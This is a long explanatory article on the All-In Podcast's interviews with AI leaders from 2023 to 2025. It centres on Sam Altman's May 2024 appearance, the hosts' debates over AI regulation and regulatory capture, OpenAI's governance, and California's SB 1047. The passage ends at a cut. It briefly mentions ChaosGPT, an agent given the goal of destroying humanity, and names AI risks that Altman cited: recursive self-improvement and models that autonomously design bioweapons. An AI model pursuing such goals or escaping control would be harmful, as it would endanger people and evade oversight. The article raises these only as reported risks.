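# All-In Podcast interviews with AI leaders, 2023 to 2025

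## What is the All-In Podcast, and what did its hosts think about regulating AI?

All-In is an American podcast about technology, business and politics. Its four hosts, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, are venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in return for a share of them. They launched the show in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic began, and by 2026 it had more than a million subscribers on YouTube. Between 2023 and 2025, several heads of leading AI companies appeared on the show, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The hosts knew the industry from the inside and in some cases had known the guests for years.

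Calacanis, who usually moderates, is an angel investor, meaning he puts his own money into companies at a very early stage. Palihapitiya worked at Facebook before founding Social Capital, an investment firm with interests in health, finance and education. Friedberg, a former Google employee, runs The Production Board, a holding company for food, farming and life-science businesses. Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, sold the office-messaging company Yammer to Microsoft for $1.2 billion in 2012, and later co-founded Craft Ventures, an investment firm that managed about $3.3 billion by 2023. He also had an AI product to sell through Glue, a workplace chat company he co-founded in 2021. Glue opened to the public in May 2024, the month Altman appeared on the show.

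Since 2022 the hosts have also run the All-In Summit, a yearly conference whose stage interviews they release as episodes. The first, in Miami Beach, had about 700 attendees. The summit then moved to Los Angeles, where about 1,950 people paid $7,500 each to attend in September 2024.

### The AI interviews, and who knew whom

| Date | Guest | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX, xAI) | All-In Summit, Los Angeles |
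| May 2024 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Podcast episode |
| September 2024 | Elon Musk | All-In Summit, Los Angeles |
| May 2025 | Sundar Pichai (Google and its parent, Alphabet) | Podcast episode, recorded at Google with Friedberg |
| May 2025 | Sergey Brin (co-founder of Google) | "All-In Live" event, Miami |
| September 2025 | Elon Musk | All-In Summit, Los Angeles |
| September 2025 | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | All-In Summit, Los Angeles |

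The hosts already knew most of these guests. Calacanis and Altman had both been early "scouts" for Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that gave company founders some of its money to invest in other people's startups. Calacanis is a friend of Musk. Sacks worked with Musk in PayPal's early days and holds an investment in SpaceX, which Musk runs. Musk spoke at each of the first four summits.

The podcast also had ties to Google. Friedberg opened his interview with Pichai by recalling that they had started at Google on the same day in 2004, according to The Singju Post's (2025) transcript. When Friedberg asked about Google's four biggest rivals in AI, Pichai replied that all of them were going to do well, and Fortune (2025) ran a story about his answer. On the episode page for *Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder*, the All-In Podcast thanks Google Cloud as one of the event's partners.

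A tie of this kind brings in guests who turn down most journalists, and it may make them talk more freely. It also gives the host a reason, whether money or friendship, to leave a weak answer unchallenged. How far that happened has to be judged from each interview.

Listeners tend to value the access the show gives them. On its Apple Podcasts page, *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, one reviewer called it a "rare window" into how successful investors think. The reviewer liked that the hosts disagree with each other and explain hard ideas simply, but wished they would sometimes invite a smart woman. In the *Jason Calacanis* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman introduced the four hosts as poker friends and partly credited their heated arguments for the show's appeal. Nitish Pahwa was more critical in a January 2023 Slate article, whose headline described the hosts as Musk's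 inner circle. Pahwa argued that they often fell back on familiar conservative talking points.

### Spring 2023: the hosts disagree

The hosts disagreed about AI regulation, at least at first. They discussed it for about 35 minutes in *E124*, released on 14 April 2023. The discussion was prompted by AutoGPT, a free program that let a language model write its own to-do list and work through it with little human help. Someone had already built ChaosGPT, a tongue-in-cheek version given the goal of destroying humanity.

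Palihapitiya wanted the government to step in early. According to the machine-made summary in Summify's *E124*, he proposed a body like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before they can be sold in America. The new body's experts would vet AI models before commercial release, much as other agencies vet new securities and aircraft. The hosts also discussed a lighter version, in which the government would make the big cloud companies run new models in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Sacks and Friedberg were sceptical because they thought it too early to write sensible rules for something nobody yet understood, and they expected other countries to press ahead while American companies waited for permission.

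A month later Altman asked a Senate committee for a federal agency that would license powerful models, and the hosts returned to the subject. Palihapitiya still favoured thoughtful oversight, according to All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E129* (2023). Friedberg doubted that regulation was practical because models were getting smaller and spreading widely, which made them harder to police. Sacks objected to the motive and called Altman's proposal regulatory capture.

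### Bill Gurley's talk on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when established companies shape rules to favour themselves over newcomers. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who won the Nobel Prize in 1982 and argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and run it for their own benefit. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark and an early investor in Uber, made the fullest version of Sacks's charge at the All-In Summit in September 2023. His talk was titled "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, described Gurley getting the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" back at the stage.

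According to Gurley, captured rules limit who may enter a market and keep prices up. Companies win such rules through political donations, time spent with officials, and the "revolving door", the movement of people between an industry and the agency that oversees it. He then discussed three industries, which the video-summary site TubeGraph describes in some detail.

Gurley had a personal connection to the telecom case because Benchmark had invested in Tropos Networks, whose equipment could cover a whole city with Wi-Fi. Hundreds of mayors wanted to offer free Wi-Fi downtown. When Philadelphia tried, Verizon and Comcast lobbied the Pennsylvania legislature for bills that protected their business. AT&T joined the lobbying, and within a couple of years more than 22 states had outlawed broadband run by cities. Gurley also cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress had passed to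 increase competition. Within five years the four largest companies' market share rose from 48% to 85%, and within ten years telecom equipment fell from 15% of venture investment to under 1%. The fall in venture investment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the telecom crash of the early 2000s happened in the same decade and would have scared off investors under any law.

The health-records case concerned Epic Systems, the largest American maker of software for patients' records. Its chief executive, Judith Faulkner, was a major donor to Barack Obama and the only company representative on his health-technology council. The 2009 stimulus law then paid doctors to buy such software. This Week Health's *Bill Gurley discusses 'Regulatory Capture' and Epic's dominance in healthcare* (2023) puts the payments at $44,000 per doctor, plus $17,000 for proving that they used it. To qualify, a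 product needed a set list of features, and the Justice Department later won record fines from smaller rivals whose products fell short. Startups usually enter a market with a simpler, cheaper product than the leader's, and a compulsory list of features prevents this. The charge of regulatory capture rests largely on Gurley's speculation that officials modelled the list on Epic's own product.

The Covid test example compared Germany with the United States. Germany examined 122 makers of rapid tests and approved 96, and a test there cost about 75 euro cents. Americans could buy from only three makers, including Abbott, and paid several times as much. The FDA official in charge of approvals had previously worked at Abbott for four years. Gurley attributed the difference to the revolving door between regulators and industry. But stricter accuracy requirements could also have reduced the number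 of approved makers, and the approval counts alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. The example was still somewhat awkward for the hosts, because Palihapitiya had held up the FDA in April as the model for regulating AI.

Gurley then put a headline about Altman's Senate testimony on the screen. He said the leading AI companies were hurrying to meet the government and were disparaging open source because they knew it was their biggest threat. On the show, an "open source" AI model usually means one whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. A startup that builds on such a model doesn't need permission from OpenAI or Google, and can compete with them without paying to train a model from scratch. Gurley called Llama 2, which Meta had released that July, "super interesting".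 In the discussion afterwards, which TubeGraph also summarises, he compared Altman's proposed agency to the Atomic Energy Commission and predicted that it would make software like the pharmaceutical industry, with Washington in charge and few new companies.

Mollman quotes a partial answer from Altman, who told senators in May that OpenAI had no wish to slow down startups or open source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things." Mollman also reports that Altman and Microsoft denied Musk's February complaint that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-maximising company under Microsoft's control. People sometimes mistake this denial for a reply to Gurley.

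Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had given more telling evidence in March, when he told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work openly because models would one day make it easy to do great harm. He also conceded that safety was not yet as strong a reason for secrecy as competition. So Gurley was right that commercial interest played a part, but the safety argument was not only a cover for it, if that is what he meant. Venture capitalists have an interest here too, as Mollman points out, since they profit when their startups can challenge the leading companies.

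Altman's later conduct fits rather badly with the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to keep rivals out. When he testified to the Senate again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) found his message far removed from his call for licences two years before, even though OpenAI still had rivals. But control of the government had changed by then, and a request for a licensing agency would have had little chance.

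Some critics accepted Gurley's examples but disputed the conclusion. A reader of the newsletter Not Boring complained that Gurley had condemned all of Washington based on a few egregious examples, without mentioning any regulation that works, until the economist Larry Summers supplied the correction. Steve Blank, a veteran of several startups, wrote from a founder's perspective in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*. Blank agreed that regulatory capture stifles new companies and that the AI leaders had gone to Congress to lock in their lead. Blank compared them to AT&T, which argued in 1921 that telephone service was a natural monopoly and kept its protected position for 63 years.

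Blank rejected the advice to stay away. A startup in medicine, finance or transport has to deal with regulators, so it needs a lobbying plan from the first day and investors who have done this before. Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and SpaceX all fought their way into markets where the rules favoured others, and Gurley was on Uber's board while it did so.

### From the summit stage to the White House

In practice, the hosts came to share Blank's view of Washington, though they did not say so explicitly. In June 2024 Sacks held a fundraiser for Donald Trump at his home in San Francisco, with tickets from $50,000 to $300,000, and raised about $12 million. Trump won in November and the next month named Sacks the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks held the post from January 2025 to March 2026 as a "special government employee", which limited him to 130 days of work a year and required neither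 Senate confirmation nor full public disclosure of his finances. Critics saw a conflict of interest because he kept business interests in the industry. He and Craft Ventures had sold their direct cryptocurrency holdings beforehand but kept investments in crypto startups.

Sacks kept appearing on the show while helping to make AI policy. Speak's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models* is a transcript of an episode from the autumn of 2025 that includes a segment on the "frenzy" of state AI laws. At the start, Calacanis joked that Sacks would be calling in from a secure government room.

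On 23 July 2025, the All-In Podcast co-hosted an event in Washington called "Winning the AI Race" with the Hill and Valley Forum, a group that brings technology executives and politicians together. Less than two years earlier, an All-In audience had cheered Silicon Valley's distance from the capital. The four hosts helped moderate a half-day of conversations with senior officials and executives such as Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. Trump gave the main speech, his first major one on AI since returning to office, and signed executive orders on AI. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, called the event a surreal fusion of podcast and policy. The hosts released the programme as a special episode.

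Sacks's own opinion had hardly changed by August 2026, when he had left his White House post. That month he told listeners that a proposed standards body for AI would start out voluntary but become compulsory. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he compared it to FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, and warned that it would put open models at a disadvantage. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) reports that he argued in the same episode that such rules lead to regulatory capture, the same complaint he had made about Altman in May 2023.

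Palihapitiya's position had shifted further. He had once wanted an FDA for AI, but now warned that too many restrictions could cause American investment to collapse. Wanting some rules is compatible with opposing excessive ones, but his emphasis had changed. His views also mattered more by then. That June, Axios (2026) judged that his opinions carried weight in the White House.

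## What did Sam Altman say about GPT-5, open source and OpenAI's structure?

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, appeared on the show on 10 May 2024, after more than a year of talk about having him on. The interview, *In conversation with Sam Altman*, lasted about an hour. Calacanis told listeners afterwards that guests don't see the questions beforehand or edit the interview. He also said the hosts had skipped Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because Altman would have declined to comment.

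### GPT-5 and free access

Sacks opened by asking when GPT-5 would come out, since press reports pointed to that summer. Altman gave no date. He said OpenAI might release its next major model differently from earlier ones and might not even call it GPT-5. He thought GPT-4's continued improvement since its release in March 2023 was a better hint of the future. People would use one AI system that got better fairly continuously, without numbered jumps, which would be easier for society to adapt to. Friedberg asked whether this meant the end of long training runs. Altman said only that one could imagine continuing to train the same model.

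Calacanis asked whether paying customers would get the new model first. Altman said it made him sad that OpenAI had not worked out how to offer GPT-4-level technology free, because it was so expensive to run. He wanted people to have cheap tools and "invent the future" themselves, rather than have an AGI invent it for them. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

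Three days later OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model at GPT-4's level, and gave free users limited access. Altman must have known this was coming. He ended the interview by offering to return after the next major launch, when he could talk "more directly". Calacanis also complained that talking to ChatGPT felt like using a CB radio, and Altman agreed that it was clunky and promised it would improve. The GPT-4o launch featured a voice mode that replied in about a third of a second. Nothing Altman said was false, but his answers would have led a listener to expect a much longer wait.

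OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a year later than Sacks had heard. It kept the name and gave free users access on the first day. Altman partly credited the free access to DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that had put a leading model in its free tier. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, he said DeepSeek had made him think differently about what free users should get.

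Altman's forecast of steady improvement was about half right. OpenAI did release upgrades every few months, but it kept numbering them and had reached GPT-6 by the autumn of 2026. It also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT overnight, and so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

### Open source

Palihapitiya asked why OpenAI kept its models closed. He cited Devin, an AI programmer that a startup had demonstrated a few weeks earlier. Volunteers had already published an open imitation that he thought was almost as good. Altman saw great roles for both open and closed models, and said OpenAI had opened some of its work and would open more. (Whisper, its speech-recognition model, was one such release.) He personally wanted an open model that ran on his phone and was as good as possible. When Calacanis asked whether OpenAI would make one, Altman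 said he didn't know, but somebody would.

Sacks asked how OpenAI could stay ahead of models that anyone could download for free. Meta had released Llama 3 the month before, and he thought it was roughly in GPT-4's class. Altman said that OpenAI was building a "useful intelligence layer", of which the model was one part, rather than trying to make the smartest set of weights. He said it would have to keep customers the way any business does, with a good product at a good price.

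That answers Sacks, and Altman has kept that view. He told Stratechery that in five years a site with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model, and that all but the most advanced models would soon become commodities. Palihapitiya had reached much the same conclusion in the hosts' recap, saying the models would end up roughly alike and companies would make their money from what they built around them.

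Calacanis asked about OpenAI's motive for closing its models. The company had first said that AI was too important for one company to own and so had to be open, but later decided its models were too dangerous to share. Calacanis said a cynic would call that a capitalistic move. Altman replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT because it wanted the world to see what was happening in AI. He said that many people used it free and without advertisements, and that the company was "fumbling our way through this" like everybody else. He added that in its first days nobody there had expected to make a language model or sell a product.

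This leaves Calacanis's question open. Free access lets people use a model on OpenAI's terms, but they can't inspect it, alter it or run it themselves, and OpenAI can withdraw it, as it did with GPT-4o. Altman never said whether danger or money had decided the matter. Palihapitiya then moved on to training data, and none of the hosts returned to the question. Sutskever had spoken more openly about the two motives to The Verge a year earlier. The point about advertisements no longer holds, since OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026.

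Altman was franker in an interview with Stratechery. He said some colleagues had worried about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because they did not know whether it was safe. He regretted some of the language OpenAI had used and accepted that the company had been too conservative. He said OpenAI set up its for-profit arm that year for a separate reason, because larger models needed far more funding. The interviewer then raised OpenAI's complaint that other companies were building on DeepSeek's free models, and asked whether the solution was to make OpenAI's models freely available too. Altman said he thought they should do that.

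On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell them. The smaller one needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has but most phones don't, so it wasn't quite the phone model Altman had talked about. That October OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that check content against a written safety policy.

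OpenAI's strongest models stayed closed. In June 2026 Altman published a long post arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). He probably still used "distributed" as he had on the podcast, to mean that very many people should be able to use what OpenAI makes.

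### One reasoning model or many scientific ones?

Altman told the hosts that he was most excited about speeding up scientific discovery, though GPT-4 clearly could not do that yet. Google DeepMind had just announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them. Friedberg pointed out that such models differ considerably from language models in design and training. Altman agreed that science would need some specialised models. He thought the missing piece was a model that could reason, because people could then connect it to chemistry simulators.

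Friedberg asked whether AI would consist of specialised models working together, as the systems in a living body interact to produce a result, or whether there would be "one model to rule them all". Altman suspected that reasoning would generalise, but called this an intuition and a hope. People can apply their general ability to reason to a new field, he said, and a model with the same core ability should be able to do so too, using special data and simulators as tools.

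Friedberg offered OpenAI's own video generator, Sora, as a counter-example. Altman conceded that Sora did not start from a language model, so "we're clearly not at that world yet". He found it strange that the best text models were autoregressive, writing one word or part of a word at a time, while the best image and video models used diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step.

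Friedberg also asked whether all the startups training models on specialized data would fail. Altman replied that he had used ChatGPT during a recent illness to work out what was wrong. Its answer was uncertain on one point, so he pasted in a research paper he hadn't read, and the answer changed. ChatGPT had used specialist knowledge without being retrained. The example was discouraging for those startups, though Altman didn't say so. In the recap, Palihapitiya drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that reasoning would come from combining many small systems.

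Four months later, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Altman's hunch has held up very well in mathematics. In July 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model not built specially for mathematics reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and general models have since solved research problems that had been open for decades. The divide between text and images has also narrowed, because the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025 was autoregressive.

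Friedberg's view has held up better in biology, where researchers still use AlphaFold and similar models to predict protein shapes. OpenAI has also made a specialized model, GPT-4b micro, with the longevity company Retro Biosciences by training a small version of GPT-4o further on protein data. It helped redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. The model falls somewhere between the two positions, since it began as a general one.

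### The firing

OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within five days. Palihapitiya raised the subject, calling it the gossip part, and Calacanis asked what had happened.

Altman described his dismissal from OpenAI but gave no reason for it. He got a text in his Las Vegas hotel room, where he was staying for a Formula 1 race, and the board dismissed him by phone the next day. He spent a few hours in a "fugue state", flew home, and by evening felt fairly happy about leaving to do AGI research. The next morning, a couple of directors called him about coming back. He hesitated because he was very upset, then agreed. Meanwhile, the board chose a different interim chief executive, and several more days of what he called craziness followed.

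Sacks asked how much of this was due to "these nonprofit board members". Altman said all of it was, since OpenAI had only a nonprofit board. Sacks then suggested a culture clash between directors with only nonprofit experience and those who knew startups. Altman began to say there had always been culture clashes, but broke off. He said that not all of those directors were his favourite people and that he strongly disagreed with their decisions. But he said he had never doubted their integrity or their commitment to safe and beneficial AGI.

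In the recap, Sacks treated his own suggestion as settled. He said there had clearly been some sort of culture clash, though the hosts knew no more than that. His suggestion fits the board badly. Of the four directors who removed Altman, only Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, matched his description. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, Adam D'Angelo had been Facebook's technology chief and ran Quora, which he co-founded, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. D'Angelo is still a director, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

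The board's public explanation at the time was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). None of the hosts raised this explanation with him.

Two of the directors, Toner and McCauley, explained themselves less than three weeks after the episode. Toner said on the TED AI Show podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had lied to her colleagues on the board to try to push her off it over a research paper. She and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that senior leaders had complained to the board of "a toxic culture of lying".

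OpenAI answered with a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's firing, rather than worries about product safety or the company's finances. The review also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, has since given the directors' complaint some support in sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit. According to Harrison Dupré, she said Altman was not telling the truth when he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board.

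Altman spoke generously of the directors. If he never doubted their integrity, their account of what he told them deserves some weight.

### Equity

Palihapitiya asked why Altman had given up any share in OpenAI. "I wish I had taken equity so I never had to answer this question," Altman replied. Sacks asked why the board didn't give him a big grant now. Palihapitiya suggested five per cent, but also asked again about the original decision. Altman explained that decision instead of addressing the grant. He said OpenAI's nonprofit board needed a majority of disinterested directors, meaning people with no financial stake in the company, and he was on the board.

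Altman's explanation holds for the board that fired him. Two of its six members, Sutskever and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, held equity. A stake for Altman would have raised that to three, leaving no majority without equity. By May 2024, however, OpenAI had rebuilt the board with six outside directors plus Altman, so he could have taken shares without ending that majority. Sacks's question was a better one, but it went unanswered.

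Altman told All-In that the idea of him not needing more money was "so deeply unimaginable" to people. He added that he would have faced fewer conspiracy theories if he had said he was trying to make a trillion dollars.

That September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman a 7% stake, worth about $10 billion. *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) says he told staff there were no current plans for this. He and the finance chief also said investors were worried because Altman had no stake. Board chair Bret Taylor confirmed that directors had discussed the idea but said they had not settled on a figure.

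When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said Altman would get no stake (Sophia, 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*). A year later the position was the same. Altman said in an interview that he had only a tiny exposure, through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup programme he used to run (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He called turning down equity a mistake that had destroyed trust. He also said that power would be "closer to true" as an explanation of his motives, and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

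### Side projects

Calacanis came closest to asking why the board had lost faith in Altman. He listed some of Altman's deals: a device with Jony Ive, the designer of the iPhone; a chip venture for which Altman was reportedly seeking $7 trillion; Humane, which made a wearable AI pin; and "the orb", an eye scanner from a company Altman had co-founded. He then asked whether the directors had distrusted Altman because they couldn't tell which opportunities were his and which were OpenAI's.

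Altman said that a device or chip-making company would not be a "Sam project" and that OpenAI would get the equity. He said people didn't know this because the deals weren't finished. He did not say whether the directors had distrusted him over it. In the recap, Calacanis announced as breaking news that all of those projects were part of OpenAI. That went well beyond Altman's answer, which covered only devices and chips, and chips only hypothetically. Humane and the company behind the orb were separate businesses in which he had personal interests.

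Altman has kept his word on devices and chips, although OpenAI had to pay for device work that had spent about a year in a separate company. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy that company, io, which Jony Ive had co-founded, for about $6.5 billion in stock, including the 23% it already owned. That October OpenAI announced that it would develop its own chips with Broadcom.

Altman's other investments still create conflicts of interest. He had personally invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, OpenAI's partner on the protein model. Chang (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that OpenAI's preparations to go public will bring closer scrutiny of such deals. Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI does not remove the conflict and may make it worse, because a chief executive who owns part of a supplier or partner but none of his own company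 gains more from a deal that favours the other side.

### The restructuring of October 2025

When Altman spoke to the hosts, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit arm with a cap on what investors could earn. The next year he told Stratechery that he would of course have set it up differently if he had known what he knew by then. The founders had chosen a nonprofit because they expected to run a research lab and publish papers.

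OpenAI replaced the arrangement on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as consider its shareholders. All its owners now hold ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted limits on raising money and ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

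In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) stressed that the nonprofit remained in control and that OpenAI had made changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. But the two boards have almost the same members, so if the Foundation overruled the company, its directors would mostly be overruling themselves. The Foundation began with seven independent directors and Altman, and all except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. One of the shared directors was to leave the company's board within a year.

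In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit over the change of structure (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, though it had held the new shares for only the last two months of that year. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks.

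In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a possible stock market listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Altman has ruled out a listing that year. In an interview quoted by Dina, he said that the nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after a listing, and that the mission would come first even if the shares fell a lot.

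## What AI regulation did Altman propose, and how did the hosts push back?

About 42 minutes into the interview, Palihapitiya asked Altman what people mean by "regulate AI", and Friedberg asked for his view of California's proposed rules. Altman said people meant very different things: some wanted to ban AI, some to forbid open source models, and others to require them. Most of what he had seen from California concerned him, and he generally feared every state making its own rules.

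Altman preferred an international agency that would examine the most powerful AI systems and make sure they underwent reasonable safety testing. He expected frontier models, the most capable at a given time, to become able to cause serious harm worldwide, and he didn't think this was decades away. He compared the agency to the global oversight of nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, where harm can spread beyond one country.

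The nuclear comparison has a real model in the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. None of the hosts pointed out that synthetic biology has no equivalent agency, and that the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors.

Altman later gave two examples of the danger he meant: recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each improvement helps produce the next, and a model that could design and deploy a bioweapon on its own. He wanted testing for any model with a reasonable chance of having such abilities, even if nobody meant to use it that way. He saw no "material threat" of this kind from GPT-4, but stopped himself from saying it posed no threat at all.

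### The $10 billion threshold

Calacanis raised regulatory capture and cited Gurley's summit talk. He said OpenAI could afford to lobby and already knew many politicians, while startups like those the hosts invest in could not keep up. Sacks had made the same charge against Altman on the show a year earlier, but this time he left it to Calacanis and, when Calacanis offered him the next question, passed it to Palihapitiya.

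Altman replied that he would be fine with a rule that applied only to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or $100 billion, "or whatever dollars". He didn't think such a threshold would burden startups.

Altman's threshold was high compared with the one in SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it eventually covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Altman's figure is the price of a whole computer, which a company uses for many jobs over several years, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of one training run. If a company writes off a $10 billion cluster evenly over four years, the cluster costs $2.5 billion a year, and spending three months training one model on all of it costs $625 million, roughly six times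 California's threshold. On the same assumptions, a $100 million run corresponds to a $1.6 billion cluster.

The result depends on the assumptions. Writing the cluster off over six years would lower the cost to about $417 million. The calculation also leaves out electricity, staff and failed runs. The bill instead priced computing at average cloud rates (Orrick, 2024), which include the cloud company's running costs and profit. If $10 billion buys 250,000 chips at $40,000 each, including buildings and networking, and each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, three months would cost about $1.4 billion, or 14 times California's threshold.

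| Threshold | Cost of a three-month run | Models covered in May 2024 | Models covered in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over $100 million at cloud prices | Probably none | Leading models from the largest companies |
| Altman's lower figure: $10 billion computer | $625 million | None | Probably the newest models from the largest companies |
| Altman's higher figure: $100 billion computer | $6.25 billion | None | Probably none |

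Companies rarely disclose where they trained a model, so the last two columns are estimates. In March 2024 Meta described two new clusters of about 24,600 Nvidia chips each. At $40,000 a chip, the chips in each cluster would have cost about $1 billion. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that training took only about a fifth of 10^26 operations. The largest AI data centres now cost tens of billions of dollars. Altman treated his two figures as roughly interchangeable, but the choice between them could now determine whether the agency had anything to test.

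A threshold set at a fixed price would also exempt more capable models each year. Altman had said half an hour earlier that making a model twice as efficient was like having twice as much computing power. By the same reasoning, developers will in time be able to build a dangerous model on a computer costing well below the threshold. In late 2024, DeepSeek used about 2,000 Nvidia chips to train its V3 model, which competed with GPT-4o.

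The offer addresses Calacanis's concern about startups, but not the rest of Gurley's argument, that large companies come to run the agencies that regulate them. An agency would be quite easy to capture if it oversaw only a few companies, all rich and far better informed than its staff. Calacanis did not pursue this objection. He compared the threshold to inspecting the few people who have the raw material for a nuclear bomb, and called the idea interesting.

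### Was Friedberg right about SB 1047?

Altman added that he was very nervous about regulatory overreach, and that governments could get this wrong by doing even a little too much or too little. Friedberg objected that California's bill and some federal proposals would let government audit a company's code, trade secrets and weights, and would require the government's "checkmark" before a company could release a model. He said reading them made you want to pull your hair out, and that none of it would make sense in 12 months anyway. Altman agreed and said there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there".

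This was mostly wrong as a description of SB 1047. On 10 May 2024, the day the episode came out, the bill was waiting for a hearing in the state Senate's appropriations committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) left the checking mainly to developers. Before training a very large model, a developer could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude any "hazardous capability". If it could not, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan with specific tests, and certify every year that it was complying. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates and publish summaries. Nobody from the state would read the code or weights, and no official had to approve a release. The text of 5 June, after further amendments,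 kept this system.

In one transcript of the All-In episode, Friedberg also wrongly says that the federal government would do the auditing. A California bill could only give that job to the state. He didn't name the federal proposals he had in mind. A September 2023 framework from senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley came closer to his description, since it called for a body that would license advanced models and could audit their developers.

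The bill did not yet have its $100 million threshold either. In the spring it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. The second test could have covered smaller companies as models became more efficient. The California Legislature replaced that test with the dollar figure on 5 June, nearly four weeks after the interview. The June text also required developers to audit how they carried out their safety plans, using outside auditors where appropriate. A California Assembly committee later proposed making outside audits compulsory from 2028.

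Friedberg could have made a better objection. A developer had to consider what its model could do after other people had retrained it, and "reasonably exclude" is a demanding standard for that, especially for a company that lets anyone download its weights. Lawmakers seem to have accepted some of this criticism, since they used "reasonable assurance" in the June text and specified that this did not mean full certainty. The penalties were also large. In the original bill, they were up to 10% of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra.

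Altman's agreement with Friedberg is odd because the bill resembled his own proposal in several ways. Its list of hazardous capabilities included biological and other weapons that could cause mass casualties, as well as cyberattacks and crimes by an AI acting autonomously that did at least $500 million of damage. It also required developers to test whether a model could help create another dangerous model, which is similar to his worry about recursive self-improvement. Apart from the threshold, the main differences were that California would act alone and that companies would test their own models.

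### Testing outputs, and leaving the details to an agency

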